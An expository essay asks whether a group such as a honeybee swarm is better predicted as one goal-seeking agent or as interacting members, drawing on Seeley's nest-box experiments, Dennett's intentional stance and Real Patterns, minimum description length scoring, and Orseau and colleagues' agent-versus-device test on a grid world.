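# Describing a group as one agent or as its parts: which predicts better?

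## What it means to describe a group as one agent or as its parts

Scientists who want to predict what a group will do can describe it in two ways. An agent-level description treats the whole group as one agent pursuing a goal. A component-level description models each member and how the members affect one another. Economists face this choice with households and political scientists with states. Biologists have described a swarm of honeybees looking for a nest in both ways, and Thomas Seeley of Cornell University worked on both descriptions.

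In late spring or early summer, a honeybee colony that has grown large enough divides. The queen leaves with roughly two thirds of the workers, several hundred scouts inspect cavities, and the swarm moves into one of them. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) treated the swarm as a single chooser and tested how well it follows a "best-of-N" rule, which is to sample some number of options and take the best. On nearly treeless Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, they offered each of five swarms five nest boxes. All five boxes had the small entrance that bees prefer, but one enclosed 40 litres and the other four only 15, a size that bees accept when nothing better is available. The people counting scouts at the boxes did not know which box was the good one. Four of the five swarms chose the 40-litre box. In the first trial, the swarm took off for it even though the scouts had found one of the mediocre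 boxes nearly four hours earlier.

List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009), in *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, built the same choice up from individual scouts. Their model runs in time steps. At each step a scout either performs a waggle dance, the movement with which a returning bee advertises a site, or does not dance. A scout who is not dancing takes up site $j$ at the next step with probability

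$$p_j = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_j + \lambda f_j$$

where $\pi_j$ is her chance of finding the site unaided, $f_j$ is the share of scouts now dancing for it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of other bees' dancing. Suppose the unaided chance is 5%, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and 40% of the scouts are dancing for the site. Then $p_j$ is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.33. For an equally findable site with no dancers it is 0.01. Once a scout has inspected a site, she dances for a time that depends on its quality, times a random error that is as likely to double the figure as to halve it. Better sites therefore get longer dances, and longer dances draw more scouts. A consensus rule then turns the dancing into a decision. In one version a site wins when it has more than twice as many dancers as the runner-up and more than a fifth of all scouts are dancing.

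No scout in this model compares two sites, and real bees seldom do. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective*, most bees in the hive never visit a site, and most of those that do visit only one. The swarm as a whole compares sites, though almost none of its members do. Whether we describe the swarm as one agent or as many bees, we expect it to usually end up in the best box, so the question is which description predicts better and how much work it takes.

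### Three stances toward a thing

Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what something will do.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. For example, Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone will follow a parabola. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that if one said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, one would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. The physical stance works on everything in principle, but in practice a computer has too many relevant variables for anyone to track, so people mostly save this stance for breakdowns. For instance, it is the only one of the three stances that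 predicts what a chess computer will do when it is unplugged.

Taking the design stance means ignoring a thing's physical details and assuming it will behave as designed. Someone who knows that a thermostat switches the heating on below a set temperature can predict what it will do without knowing whether it uses a metal strip or a chip. The prediction holds as long as the device is in working order. It fails for Dennett's example of an alarm clock full of liquid helium, whose behavior has to be predicted from physics.

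To take the intentional stance toward something is to treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In the procedure Dennett (1981) gave in *True Believers*, the predictor works out what the object ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, then expects it to act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. His standard case is a chess program too complicated for even its designers to predict from the code. An opponent can still ask what the best move would be, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect that move. This seldom singles out one move, but perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. The prediction fails if the machine breaks, or if it works perfectly but plays badly.

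The intentional stance is almost too easy to adopt. Dennett worried that one could say the lectern he was speaking from believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He ruled this out because the attribution adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its desires to fit. A thermostat is closer to a borderline case because, as Orseau and colleagues note, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed drawing the line by whether a goal unites behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. The goal of getting food unites these episodes, while no single physiological story is likely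 to cover them all and leave out the rest of the animal's behaviour. In a thermostat, one mechanism already covers every case, so no goal is needed to unite them.

An agent-level description of a group applies the intentional stance to the whole group. A component-level description can be either mechanical or intentional. In the bee model, each scout follows a simple stochastic rule, which is closer to the design stance, but a model of a household could give each spouse separate goals and beliefs. Choosing between the group and its members is therefore a separate question from choosing between goals and mechanisms. If one kind of component model predicts worse than an agent-level model, that need not count against the other kind.

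### What each model contains

To compare two descriptions, one has to write both as models that give probabilities. Orseau and colleagues wrote a goal-based model of this kind for a formal test of whether a system is better described as an agent or as a mere input-output device. The model has four parts. A utility function scores outcomes and represents the goal. A model of the environment gives the probability of each observation that might follow an action, and represents the beliefs. A choice rule picks the action with the highest expected value. An error rate, $\epsilon$, is the probability that the system does something else. For the swarm, the goal is the best nest, the beliefs cover the boxes that scouts have found so far, and the rule is to choose the best of those.

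The model needs an error rate. Without one, it would predict that a swarm always takes the best box it knows of. The probability of choosing a mediocre box after scouts had found the good one would then be zero. One of the five swarms on Appledore did choose a mediocre box, and that single trial would be enough to refute the model.

A component-level model needs a list of members, a state for each, a rule for how each state changes, a term for how members influence one another, and a rule that combines their separate acts into the group's act. List and colleagues simulated 200 scouts and five sites over 300 time steps. Their model can be specified briefly because every scout follows the same rule, with only a few numbers to set. Models of people usually can't be specified so briefly, because people differ.

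Some descriptions fall in between. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* uses a model that tracks the proportion of scouts committed to each site. This proportion rises as uncommitted scouts find the site or respond to its dancers, and falls as scouts drop out or receive "stop-signals" from bees committed elsewhere. With five sites, the model has five changing quantities, while the scout-by-scout model tracks 200 bees. It represents the parts as populations, and the paper uses it to study how the colony, as one organism, responds to differences in nest quality.

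### Scoring two models

The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, measured in bits. An outcome with probability ½ gives a loss of 1 bit, one with probability 0.9 gives 0.15 bits, one with probability 0.1 gives 3.3 bits, and one with probability zero gives an infinite loss. Losses add up over a series of outcomes, and the total is about the number of binary digits that a sender and a receiver who share the model need to transmit the outcomes.

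Suppose a sequence of 100 symbols has 90 ones and 10 zeros. A fair coin gives every symbol probability ½, so encoding the sequence takes 100 bits. With a coin that gives a one 90% of the time, the ones take 13.7 bits and the zeros 33.2, or 46.9 in all. But this comparison favors the second coin, because its rate was chosen after looking at the sequence. If the sender and receiver had instead agreed beforehand on nine possible rates, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, naming one of them would take about 3.2 bits. That brings the total to about 50 bits, still half the 100 bits for the fair coin. If the sequence had held 52 ones, the best rate on the list would have been 0.5, and encoding it with the fitted coin would have taken 103 bits, three more than with the fair one. Counting the bits used to name the rate keeps a flexible model from appearing better just because it fits noise.

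The sum of the two charges is the two-part description length:

$$L = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given the model})$$

The minimum description length principle is to prefer the model for which this sum is smallest. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls the simple version "crude" and explains why using it successfully in practice requires a refined one. One difficulty, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains, is that stating a parameter requires rounding it, and the choice of rounding affects the result. The "prequential" code avoids this by stating no parameter. It predicts each symbol from the symbols before it and adds up the losses. For the sequence above, one simple predictor sets the probability of a one to (ones so far + 1) / (symbols so far + 2), which starts at ½ and adjusts as symbols arrive. Its total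 loss is 50.6 bits, whatever the order of the symbols.

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the same data. It is equivalent to a difference in bits, because each bit of advantage doubles the ratio. Here the learning predictor beats the fair coin by 49.4 bits, a Bayes factor of about 7 × 10¹⁴. For someone who initially thought the two models equally likely, this is also the odds in favor of the learning predictor after seeing the data.

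Held-out data are data that nobody used to build or choose the model. Suppose the next 100 symbols contain only 60 ones. Encoding them now takes 142 bits with the 0.9 coin and still takes 100 with the fair coin. A model can describe past data compactly but predict new data poorly if the process has changed, or if the modeller tried many models and kept the one that happened to fit best.

The same arithmetic applies to the swarms. Orseau and colleagues derived a formula for the probability of a series of choices under a goal-based model when the error rate is unknown and all rates are treated as equally likely. With two options, one of them better, 90 good choices out of 100 come to 50.6 bits, exactly as in the coin example. For five swarms choosing among five boxes, with four hits and one miss, the probability is 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 120, which is 6.9 bits. A model in which each swarm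 picks a box at random gives 1 in 3,125, or 11.6 bits. The Bayes factor is 26 in favour of the goal. Five trials are few, but this is respectable evidence that swarms do better than picking at random, which few people doubted. The comparison leaves out scouts and dances, so it provides no evidence about them.

### More accurate, shorter, cheaper

Someone who calls one description of a group better may mean that it is more accurate, with a lower log loss on new data. They may also mean that it is shorter, with fewer bits for the model and data together, or that it takes less computation to run or less measurement to set up.

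Descriptions of a chess program can differ greatly in accuracy, length and the calculation they require. If the program involves no randomness, a copy of its code predicts every move exactly, but the code may be very long. "It plays to win" is very short, but it leaves several moves open. Using it to predict a move also takes a lot of calculation, because the person predicting has to find the best move, and Dennett noted that they may not be as good at this as the computer.

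Standard description length does not count the computation an agent needs to plan. Orseau and colleagues discuss a variant, the speed prior, that penalises computing time. They note that if the penalty applies to devices but not to agents' planning, everything may start to look like an agent, so they suggest penalising goals as well. Anyone who describes a group as behaving optimally should check whether the model leaves out the computation needed to optimise.

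Dennett's best-known example of how much calculation an intentional description avoids involves a Martian who can predict human beings from physics alone. The Martian and an Earthling both watch Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour, to pick up a bottle of wine. From that call alone, the Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision along the route. Dennett held that a Martian without the intentional description would be missing a real pattern, and that beliefs are therefore more than a convenience for slow thinkers. A stockbroker ordering shares by telephone, for example, could have used countless different finger movements and sounds to place the same order, with the same effect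 on the market. Dennett later made the same point in terms of compression, using a chess player built in a cellular automaton.

Describing a bee swarm as one agent mainly reduces how much has to be measured. Predicting the swarm's choice from its goal requires the volume and entrance size of each box and some idea of which boxes the scouts have found. Running the scout model forward from a particular moment requires knowing which bees are dancing, for which site and for how much longer. Seeley and Buhrman had to videotape the dances to study them, while one person walking round the boxes every half hour could follow the choice.

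### What is being predicted, and against what

Dennett conceded that the intentional stance is hopeless at predicting exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but it can do well on coarser predictions, such as that the trader will not buy utilities today. Groups raise the same issue. "The swarm takes the best box" predicts the swarm's choice, but predicting whether a given bee will dance in the next minute requires a model of individual bees. Such a model will almost automatically do better at describing 200 scouts' movements over an afternoon, though its extra detail may not help describe five final choices.

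Interventions can reveal differences between the two descriptions that the swarm's final choices don't. In a preliminary experiment, Seeley and Buhrman waited until a swarm clearly favoured a 40-litre box over a 15-litre one, then enlarged the favourite's entrance, because bees dislike large entrances. Visits to it fell sharply, and within an hour the swarm took off for the smaller box. The goal-based description fits this well, since the smaller box had become the best available option. If we instead made the bees copy each other's dances without inspecting the sites, the goal-based description would still predict that the swarm chooses the best box. In the simulations of List and colleagues, however, a high rate of such mimicking made the swarm less reliable, and so did a low value of $\lambda$, which makes scouts respond less to each other's advertising. These results come from a model,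 and it would be hard to make real bees mimic each other, but they show where the two descriptions make different predictions.

The remaining source of trouble is the choice of rival model against which a description is scored. The fitted coin beat the fair coin by about 50 bits. But if the ten zeros had fallen at every tenth place, a better rival would be available. With an agreed list of a hundred rules of the form "a zero at every $k$th place", naming the right rule takes under 7 bits, and the data then need no more. The fitted coin compares poorly with that rule, although its own score is the same as before. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) stresses how much freedom there is in setting up a two-part code, and in particular that the prior over models determines how many bits each one takes. Naming the goal "choose the best nest" takes 3 bits if it is on a list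 of eight goals, and about 20 if the list has a million.

The most common weak rival to a one-agent description of a group is a model of the parts that leaves out their interactions. If $\lambda$ is zero in the bee model, each scout searches alone. A one-agent description would probably predict the swarm's choices better than this version, but only because the model omits the dances. A model of the parts can also be a weak rival if it makes the parts more sophisticated than necessary. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* models house-hunting ants that each apply a simple threshold to the nest in front of them instead of comparing nests directly. A one-agent description of the colony that seemed short next to a model of ants comparing nests would then have to compete with a much shorter model of the parts.

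## A chess player built in the Game of Life

Nobody has an exact model of the bees in a swarm, so any comparison between predicting from the swarm's goal and predicting from its scouts depends partly on how good the scout model is. The Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway, avoids this problem because every cell follows one known rule. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagined a chess player inside this grid and compared predicting it cell by cell with predicting it as a player who wants to win. He used the comparison to argue that beliefs and desires are real.

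### From cells to chess moves

Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell turns off or stays off. For example, in a horizontal row of three on cells with no other cells on nearby, the middle cell has two neighbours on and stays on, while each end cell has only one and turns off. The off cells directly above and below the middle have three each and turn on, so the row becomes a column. A tick later, it becomes a row again.

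A glider is a group of five "on" cells that regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along and one cell further down. Someone who knows this can find where a glider will be after 400 ticks by counting 100 cells along and 100 down, instead of using the rule to recompute the cells around it 400 times. The shortcut works unless something gets in the glider's way, such as an "eater", a configuration that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then recover its own shape. Dennett compared talk of gliders and eaters to the design stance.

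Streams of gliders can carry signals, and in principle one could assemble gliders, eaters and similar parts into a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program. William Poundstone, whose book on the Game of Life Dennett used, calculated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would need about 10¹³ cells. At a millimetre per cell, the screen would be three kilometres across. A universal machine could run a chess program, so Dennett asked his readers to imagine one playing chess against itself.

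An observer could predict the chess player's next move by applying the rule to every cell. By Dennett's figures, this takes roughly 10¹⁸ updates, for a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand ticks. An observer who recognised the Turing machine could follow its symbols and states instead, with much less work. An observer who recognised a chess player could work out White's best move and expect the stream of gliders that stands for it, but would need a key that pairs glider streams with moves. The cell rule never fails, but stray cells can drift in and break the Turing machine, which could make both of the other predictions wrong. The chess prediction has the most risk of error because the program may also play badly.

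Dennett estimated that the intentional stance usually eliminates about 90% of the legal moves in chess. Suppose every position has 30 legal moves, so naming one takes 4.9 bits. If the intentional stance leaves three candidates and the actual move is among them 95% of the time, naming the move takes about 2 bits on average, which saves about 230 bits over a game of 80 moves. If the program's code took a million bits to write down and its play varied from game to game, the code would become the shorter description after about 6,000 games.

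The cell rule itself greatly compresses the grid's history. Listing every cell at each of 300,000 ticks would take 3 × 10¹⁸ bits, but the starting grid and the rule reproduce the whole history from about 10¹³ bits. The chess description does not reproduce any of the cells. When Dennett called the scale of compression "stupendous", he was comparing amounts of calculation.

### Bars seen through noise

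Dennett took his definition of a pattern from a simpler example. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced all six by printing ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row. This made five black bars, a pattern he called "bar code". The program also corrupted some of the dots, so the bars were almost perfect in one picture, blurred in others and invisible in the last.

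Sending a frame dot by dot, as what Dennett called a "bit map", takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, the sender can name the bar code and list the nine positions at 10 bits each, which takes a little over 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, as in two of Dennett's frames, listing all 225 positions would take 2,250 bits, but a code that uses the fact that errors are rarer than correct dots needs about 730. If half the dots are wrong, no code takes fewer than 900 bits on average.

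Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett treated a series as random if no description shorter than the bit map reproduces it. He defined a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Rewriting a frame in base-16 digits would hide the bars from a human reader, but the short description would still exist. The last frame has no pattern, even though the same program printed it.

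Dennett rejected the shortcut of naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter, because a general code must be able to send any frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so each name would be 900 bits long.

People also want different things from a description. An exact copy requires every exception, but for other purposes "bar code with 25% noise" may be enough, and then two frames with different wrong dots count as the same. Dennett developed this point with two interpreters, Jones and Brown, who both make money betting on the next dot in a series. Jones sees the bar code and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong on only 5% of dots.

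If Jones's error rate is 25%, he needs 0.81 bits per dot to record his errors and Brown needs 0.29, a difference of about 470 bits per frame. If Brown's extra rule takes 600 bits to state, Jones has the shorter total description of one frame, but Brown has the shorter description of two, provided the rule holds in both. Jones can reply that he places many more bets in the time Brown spends calculating, and so gets just as rich. Dennett thought the choice between them depends on how serious the errors are and how much work the calculation takes. Engineers make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics and ignore Einstein's corrections.

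In a second version, Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella, and attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Both predict her well over the long run, but they err on different occasions, and they may disagree about something as grave as whether she will kill herself. Dennett held that if neither can use his misses to improve, there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs are really Ella's. This does not protect an interpretation that survives only because its defender keeps inventing odd beliefs to explain each failure, since each invented belief adds bits in a description-length comparison. Dennett's conclusion also requires the two interpreters to have nearly equal total scores. If a one-agent description of a group and a description of its members err on different occasions, we can still add up the losses, and one total will usually be lower.

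### The argument for beliefs

Dennett's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some data have a description shorter than the full listing. Whether they do is a fact about the data, and data of this kind contain a real pattern.
2. Describing people in terms of beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour reliably, with a tiny fraction of the calculation that a physical prediction would need.
3. This can work only if there is some order in their behaviour to exploit.
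4. Beliefs and desires are the terms in which we describe that order, so they are as real as other patterns.

Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, abstract points that physicists accept because they are useful. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching sentence-like structures exist in the brain. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and replace talk of beliefs altogether. Dennett replied that a description detailed enough to predict what we now treat as noise might be so cumbersome that it hardly improved on the bit map. In response to the suggestion that our success in predicting people from their beliefs is a shared illusion, he pointed out that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but not by betting on them.

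He also thought that such patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. Comparing these two changes is an intervention test, and a description in terms of beliefs identifies the one with the larger effect.

The argument is weakest in moving from step 1 to step 2. Step 1 concerns the bits needed to reproduce data exactly, and step 2 concerns the work needed to predict some of the data with some errors. As the chess example shows, a description can greatly reduce one without reducing the other. The argument is stronger if we take the data to be a person's actions, such as whether she ducks when someone throws a brick, and count errors against the description. Beliefs then do shorten the description of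 what people do, although they leave out nearly everything their atoms do.

The paper reappeared in 2026 in an MIT Press volume about its influence. Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter but died before he could, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview with the volume's co-editor, Tyler Millhouse. Several of the replies below therefore come from other philosophers.

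### A calculator without limits

Dennett imagines Martian physicists who can predict people's behavior from physics alone. They could also forecast the closing level of the Dow Jones index without mentioning a buyer or a seller. An objector can say that the Martians' predictions are at least as accurate as ours, and that we therefore attribute beliefs to people only because we can't do the physical calculations.

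On Dennett's definition, a pattern's reality doesn't depend on who is looking. The bars are in the frame even for someone who can memorise all 900 dots. But the objector may still think that anything we could in principle do without is a convenience and not part of the world. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace, 2024) argues that this standard would reduce almost all of physics to a convenience. A sealed box of water holds around 10²⁴ molecules, and a full description of them takes six numbers for each. Physicists instead describe a fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary across the box. If the fluid is only a convenient fiction, then atoms are too, because a deeper theory describes them as nuclei and electrons, and a still deeper one describes those as excitations of fields. Even the Standard Model of particle physics approximates some theory that nobody has yet found.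 I find it hard to see how the objector could avoid concluding that scientists are convenient fictions too.

Wallace argues in reply that the pattern exists, but the objector is right that predicting from it is no more accurate than predicting from the parts. Someone who knows the full state of the parts and the exact rule, and can run it, will never do worse than someone reasoning from goals. This matters more for groups than for brains, because the calculation is often feasible for groups. Predicting the chess player from its cells would take about 10¹⁸ updates, but the bee model of List and colleagues, with 200 scouts and 300 time steps, takes 60,000. A laptop can do that in well under a second, so describing a swarm as one agent reduces the measurement needed more than the calculation.

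### Which language, and which data

A description's length depends on the language it uses. In a language with a single word for chess, "it plays chess to win" is very short. In a language that mentions only cells, the description must first define the board, the pieces and the key that pairs gliders with moves. Information theorists have shown that the shortest descriptions of the same data in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. If that program takes 5,000 bits, it exceeds the 230 bits saved on one game, but not the 23,000 saved on a hundred. The sensible remedy is to choose the language before looking at the data and then collect plenty of data.

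The choice of data is harder to settle. Millhouse has objected that Dennett doesn't say how rich a data set must be before we can infer what exists from a model's success. Two chess programs might choose the same moves by different methods, and a list of moves would not distinguish them, though a record of how long each program took might. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse also questioned Dennett's view that a simple high-level model is a compressed version of the system's fine-grained behaviour, arguing that what data scientists do in practice undermines it. One might doubt that view in the chess example because nobody could recover the states of the cells from the moves.

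According to a Santa Fe Institute article, Millhouse thinks compressibility is not enough to judge a pattern by, and proposes asking how hard it is to interpret the system as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to translate the system's states into the terms of the model. This rules out a trick that Dennett's definition allows. Someone could write a key that pairs the first 80 states of any flickering grid with the 80 moves of a famous game, then claim that the grid played that game. At 4.9 bits per move, the key takes about 390 bits, the same as listing the moves. The length of the key should count for groups too, because an analyst who decides afterwards which of a crowd's many movements was its "decision" is writing a key of this kind.

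### A table that plays chess

Some philosophers accept that the intentional stance predicts well but deny that this shows a mind is present. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that converses by looking up replies its programmers wrote in advance for every sensible conversation up to an hour long. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Christopher Peacocke, in *Sense and Content* (1983), described a human body that a computer on Mars controls by radio, using a list of responses to every possible history of stimulation. The body would behave like a person, but it seems to be only a puppet.

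Dennett answered that such cases could never exist because they would need too many entries. Chess alone has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so anything that actually plays well must be working out its moves. Block reasonably replied that his claim was about what intelligence is, and a machine can be a counterexample to a definition even if nobody could build it.

Another response, based on compression, is to widen the data to include how a system behaves when someone interferes with it. Without interference, a chess lookup table and a search program can make identical moves. If we erase one entry from the table, it fails only in that position. If we damage the part of the program that values rooks, it misplays rooks in game after game. A goal-based description then fits only the program. The table's moves still have a pattern, which came from whoever worked out the entries.

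Peacocke's puppet also raises the question of which thing is the agent. It may well be right to predict the body using beliefs and desires, but these might belong to the computer, or to the computer and the body together. The same question can arise for groups. Suppose a hundred people in a square move as one because each follows instructions through an earpiece. Describing the crowd as one agent would predict its movements very well. Describing its parts, with one person deciding and a hundred obeying, would also do so, and only this description would predict what happens when the radio fails.

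Someone who thinks that having beliefs requires the right kind of inner process will reject step 4 of Dennett's argument, and no amount of predictive success will persuade them. Dennett accepted that consequence because he thought there was nothing more to having beliefs than the pattern.

### Is compression enough?

Other critics think that a pattern needs more than a short description to exist. John Haugeland argued in *Pattern and Being* that chess pieces and moves depend on standards that players hold the game to. Something that moved like a rook on some turns and like a bishop on others would not be a rook, even if someone noticed a regularity in its moves. Log loss already captures part of this demand, because a description that allows any move saves no bits, and the more firmly a description rules things out, the more bits it saves when it is right.

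James Ladyman and Don Ross added requirements in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). A real pattern must be "projectible", meaning that it supports predictions beyond the data it was found in. It must also have a model with less "logical depth" than the bit map, which is roughly the running time of the shortest program that generates it. Finally, it must be a pattern that no physically possible device can predict from another real pattern of lower depth. The first requirement excludes curves fitted to noise, and the last excludes redundant patterns. The last also answers the super-physicists, because a device that physics forbids cannot make a pattern redundant.

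McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objected that this appeal to physics is circular, because the criterion was supposed to tell us what the world contains without assuming any of it first. He also read the last requirement as allowing only one real pattern per data set, and offered sea level as a counterexample. The sea surface bulges by about 20 kilometres at the equator because the Earth rotates. It also stands some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the planet's mass is uneven. Tides and winds add smaller differences. The bulge can be described briefly but with a lot of noise, and the local patterns take longer to describe but are more exact, yet each has a cause.

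McAllister concluded that all patterns are equally real. Any data set equals any pattern plus a remainder, and on his view something in the world must have produced both parts. He added that the pattern that compresses the data best can change with the noise, even when the cause behind a pattern stays the same. I think this second point is more useful here, because a one-agent description of a group could predict better than a description of its parts in one setting and worse in another, without any change in how the members affect one another. A single comparison therefore should not settle the question for good. The first point makes the word "real" of little use for choosing between patterns, but we can still compare how well two patterns predict held-out data.

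In *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter for the same volume, Ladyman gave a different reason for caution about the Game of Life. The only data about a glider are which cells are on, whereas objects in real science show up in several independent kinds of measurement. Atoms won general acceptance when very different methods of counting them agreed, and tectonic plates did when magnetic data from the ocean floor supported evidence from rocks and fossils. Ladyman held that people and social structures have the same status as physical objects if they pass this kind of check.

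### Groups that pass the same test

Dennett's chess player is made of an enormous number of gliders and eaters spread over three kilometres of screen, none of which plays chess. His argument does not require an agent to have a brain or a skin. If the player has beliefs about the board because treating it as a player shortens the description of what it does, then a swarm or a company also has beliefs when treating it as an agent shortens the description of what it does. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, counts democracies among the things to which the approach applies. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends group agents on additional grounds, concerning how a group reaches its judgments.

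Dennett's test for a real pattern is easy to pass. For the five swarms on Appledore Island, the best-box model saved 4.7 bits over listing their choices, and picking that goal from an agreed list of eight uses 3 of those bits. By his definition, the remaining 1.7 bits are enough for a real pattern, and so for saying that a swarm wants the best nest. But the test compares each description only with the full listing, not with rival descriptions. A model of the scouts can therefore pass it too, and may predict the swarm's choice better.

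## A moving object in a grid world, and a pair of robots

Orseau and colleagues compared rival descriptions of a single moving object, a step that Dennett's test leaves out. They calculated the probability that the object is an agent with a goal rather than a device that reacts to its surroundings. They did not apply the calculation to groups, but it extends to a pair of robots with little change.

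Their object is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right at each step on a grid with walls. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) are fixed in place. The researchers chose the triangle's moves themselves so they could test movements that look purposeful to a person and others that don't.

### Devices and agents on a grid

A device in this test reacts to two things: the direction of its last move and what is in the cell in front of it, which can be a wall, a balloon of one of the four colours, or nothing. This makes 24 situations. A deterministic device has one fixed move for each, so there are 4²⁴ such devices, nearly 300 trillion.

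Orseau and colleagues didn't pick one of them. They used a mixture, which means averaging the probabilities that many models give to the same data, with each model weighted by its prior probability. They included devices that act partly at random, and with equal weights the average reduces to a simple formula. The probability of a move in a given situation is

$$\frac{\text{times the object has made this move in this situation} + 1}{\text{times it has been in this situation} + 4}$$

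The object's first move in any situation has probability ¼ and takes 2 bits to encode. If the object makes the same move every time it returns to that situation, the move takes 1.3 bits, then 1, then 0.8. Describing an object as a device therefore takes few bits if it meets few situations and always reacts the same way in each.

The goal of an agent in this test is to reach one of the balloons. For each balloon, the researchers computed which moves from each cell lie on a shortest route. The agent errs at a rate ε, as before, and equally good moves are equally likely. The agent mixture averages over all error rates, as in the formula that gave 6.9 bits for the swarms on Appledore Island. It also averages over the four goals, each with a weight of ¼, so specifying one takes 2 bits.

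Arora and Doshi (2018) define inverse reinforcement learning as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. Researchers in this field usually estimate the agent's goal. Orseau and colleagues instead added up the probabilities over all the goals, because they wanted to know whether the object had any of them.

They then gave "agent" and "device" equal prior odds. If $M_g$ is the probability that the agent mixture gave to the observed moves and $M_d$ is the probability that the device mixture gave to them, then

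$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Someone with other prior odds would multiply them by the Bayes factor between the two mixtures.

### Six ways of moving

The table gives the log loss of each mixture on six trajectories, converted to bits from the natural logarithms that Orseau and colleagues used.

| How the triangle moved | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles, for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
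| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Onward until it met a wall, then turning | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Towards one balloon, then away to the green one | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| At random, for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The device model predicts the circling far better, because it needs only a few fixed reactions and no balloon explains the movement. On the straight run to the magenta balloon, the agent model is 9.9 bits ahead. If the two models were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 940 to 1 that the object is an agent. Someone who thought beforehand that only one moving object in a thousand is an agent would end up with roughly even odds.

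The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. The agent model still predicted its path better, by 16.6 bits. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, so an object that gets there, even clumsily, is unlikely to have done so by fixed reactions.

One might say that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them. The researchers considered this reading and thought that a simple reactive rule, to turn right when there is a wall in front, described it better. But avoiding walls was not among the four goals in the agent mixture. The 65.7 bits are what it costs to explain the movement by a wish for balloons, and a longer list of goals might have brought the agent model much closer. (The posterior they printed for this run doesn't match the two losses, but the device model wins by a wide margin on either figure.)

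For the triangle that changed direction, they altered the agent model. With a single goal throughout, the agent model would have needed 132.9 bits, 40 more than the device model, and the test would have classed the triangle as a device. They therefore let the agent change its goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1), which adds fewer than 5 bits over 25 steps if the goal never changes. The agent model then needed 43.7 bits, 49 fewer than the device model. They made no similar improvement to the device model, such as letting it change its reactions halfway. Whether the test classed the triangle as an agent depended on how much work had gone into each model, and the same will be true of groups.

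The random trajectory produced a posterior of 92% for "device". But listing 100 moves, each one of four, takes 200 bits, which is fewer than either mixture needed, so neither had captured a pattern. The 92% arose because the calculation assumes that one of the two mixtures is right, so their probabilities must add up to one. A high posterior for a group agent could arise the same way, if both descriptions of the group were bad and the description of it as its parts was slightly worse.

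### If computing is free

Besides the small class of devices with 24 situations, Orseau and colleagues considered the largest class a computer could represent, which contains every program that reads the object's inputs and gives probabilities for its next move. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more.

One such program contains a planner and a description of some goal. It works out the best move for that goal and predicts that move. If the planner takes *c* bits to write down, we can also describe any agent whose goal takes ℓ bits as a device in about *c* + ℓ bits. So describing an agent as a device takes at most *c* bits more than describing it as an agent, however long we watch it.

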